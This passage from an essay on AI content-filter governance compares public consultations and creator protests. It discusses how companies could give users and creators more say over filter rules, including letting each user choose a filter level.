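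| Case | Who took part | What they could do | Who had little or no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Propose and vote on principles for an experimental model | People outside the US; creators as a group |
| Model Spec consultation | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank replies and explain why | People who don't read English; creators as a group |
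| Stack Overflow strike | Moderators and active contributors | Stop work and negotiate | People accused of posting AI answers |
| Wikipedia summaries | Volunteer editors | Object in public, with the Foundation dependent on them | Readers |

A representative sample has its own weakness, because most members of the public have never had a filter interfere with their writing. They may not realise that a rule against graphic violence will also block a war novel. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of how a model behaves and letting them discuss the principles with one another. Experiments on content juries suggest that both informing people and letting them deliberate would also help the result seem legitimate, though neither would guarantee that the company follows it.

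A company could improve both who takes part and how much power they have, since these are separate choices. It could commit in advance either to adopt any proposal that passes a stated threshold, within limits set by law and safety, or to publish its reasons for refusing. It could also draw a random sample from its own users for questions about over-blocking, where they know most, and include outsiders when a rule protects people other than users. Creators would still lose some votes, but they would find that easier to accept than a survey the company could ignore.

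### Choosing a limit instead of voting on it

Latitude, Luka, Character.AI, Civitai and OpenAI did not put their filter changes to a binding vote of creators. Some services, such as AI Dungeon, let each user choose a limit, and Google's AI Studio is meant to do the same. OpenAI's Model Spec also lets users and developers change a model's default behaviours, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules.

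Creators want different things, and neither a survey nor a strike can solve that problem. Letting each of them choose a filter level avoids it. OpenAI writes that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and suggests that future consultations could produce several defaults. A horror writer and a parent could then use the same model without either having to outvote the other.

Individual choice works best for rules that protect users from material they don't want to see. It cannot settle how a service should treat a real person's face or sexual content involving children, because those rules protect someone other than the person choosing. It also requires the company to know which users are adults, and age checks have themselves drawn complaints.
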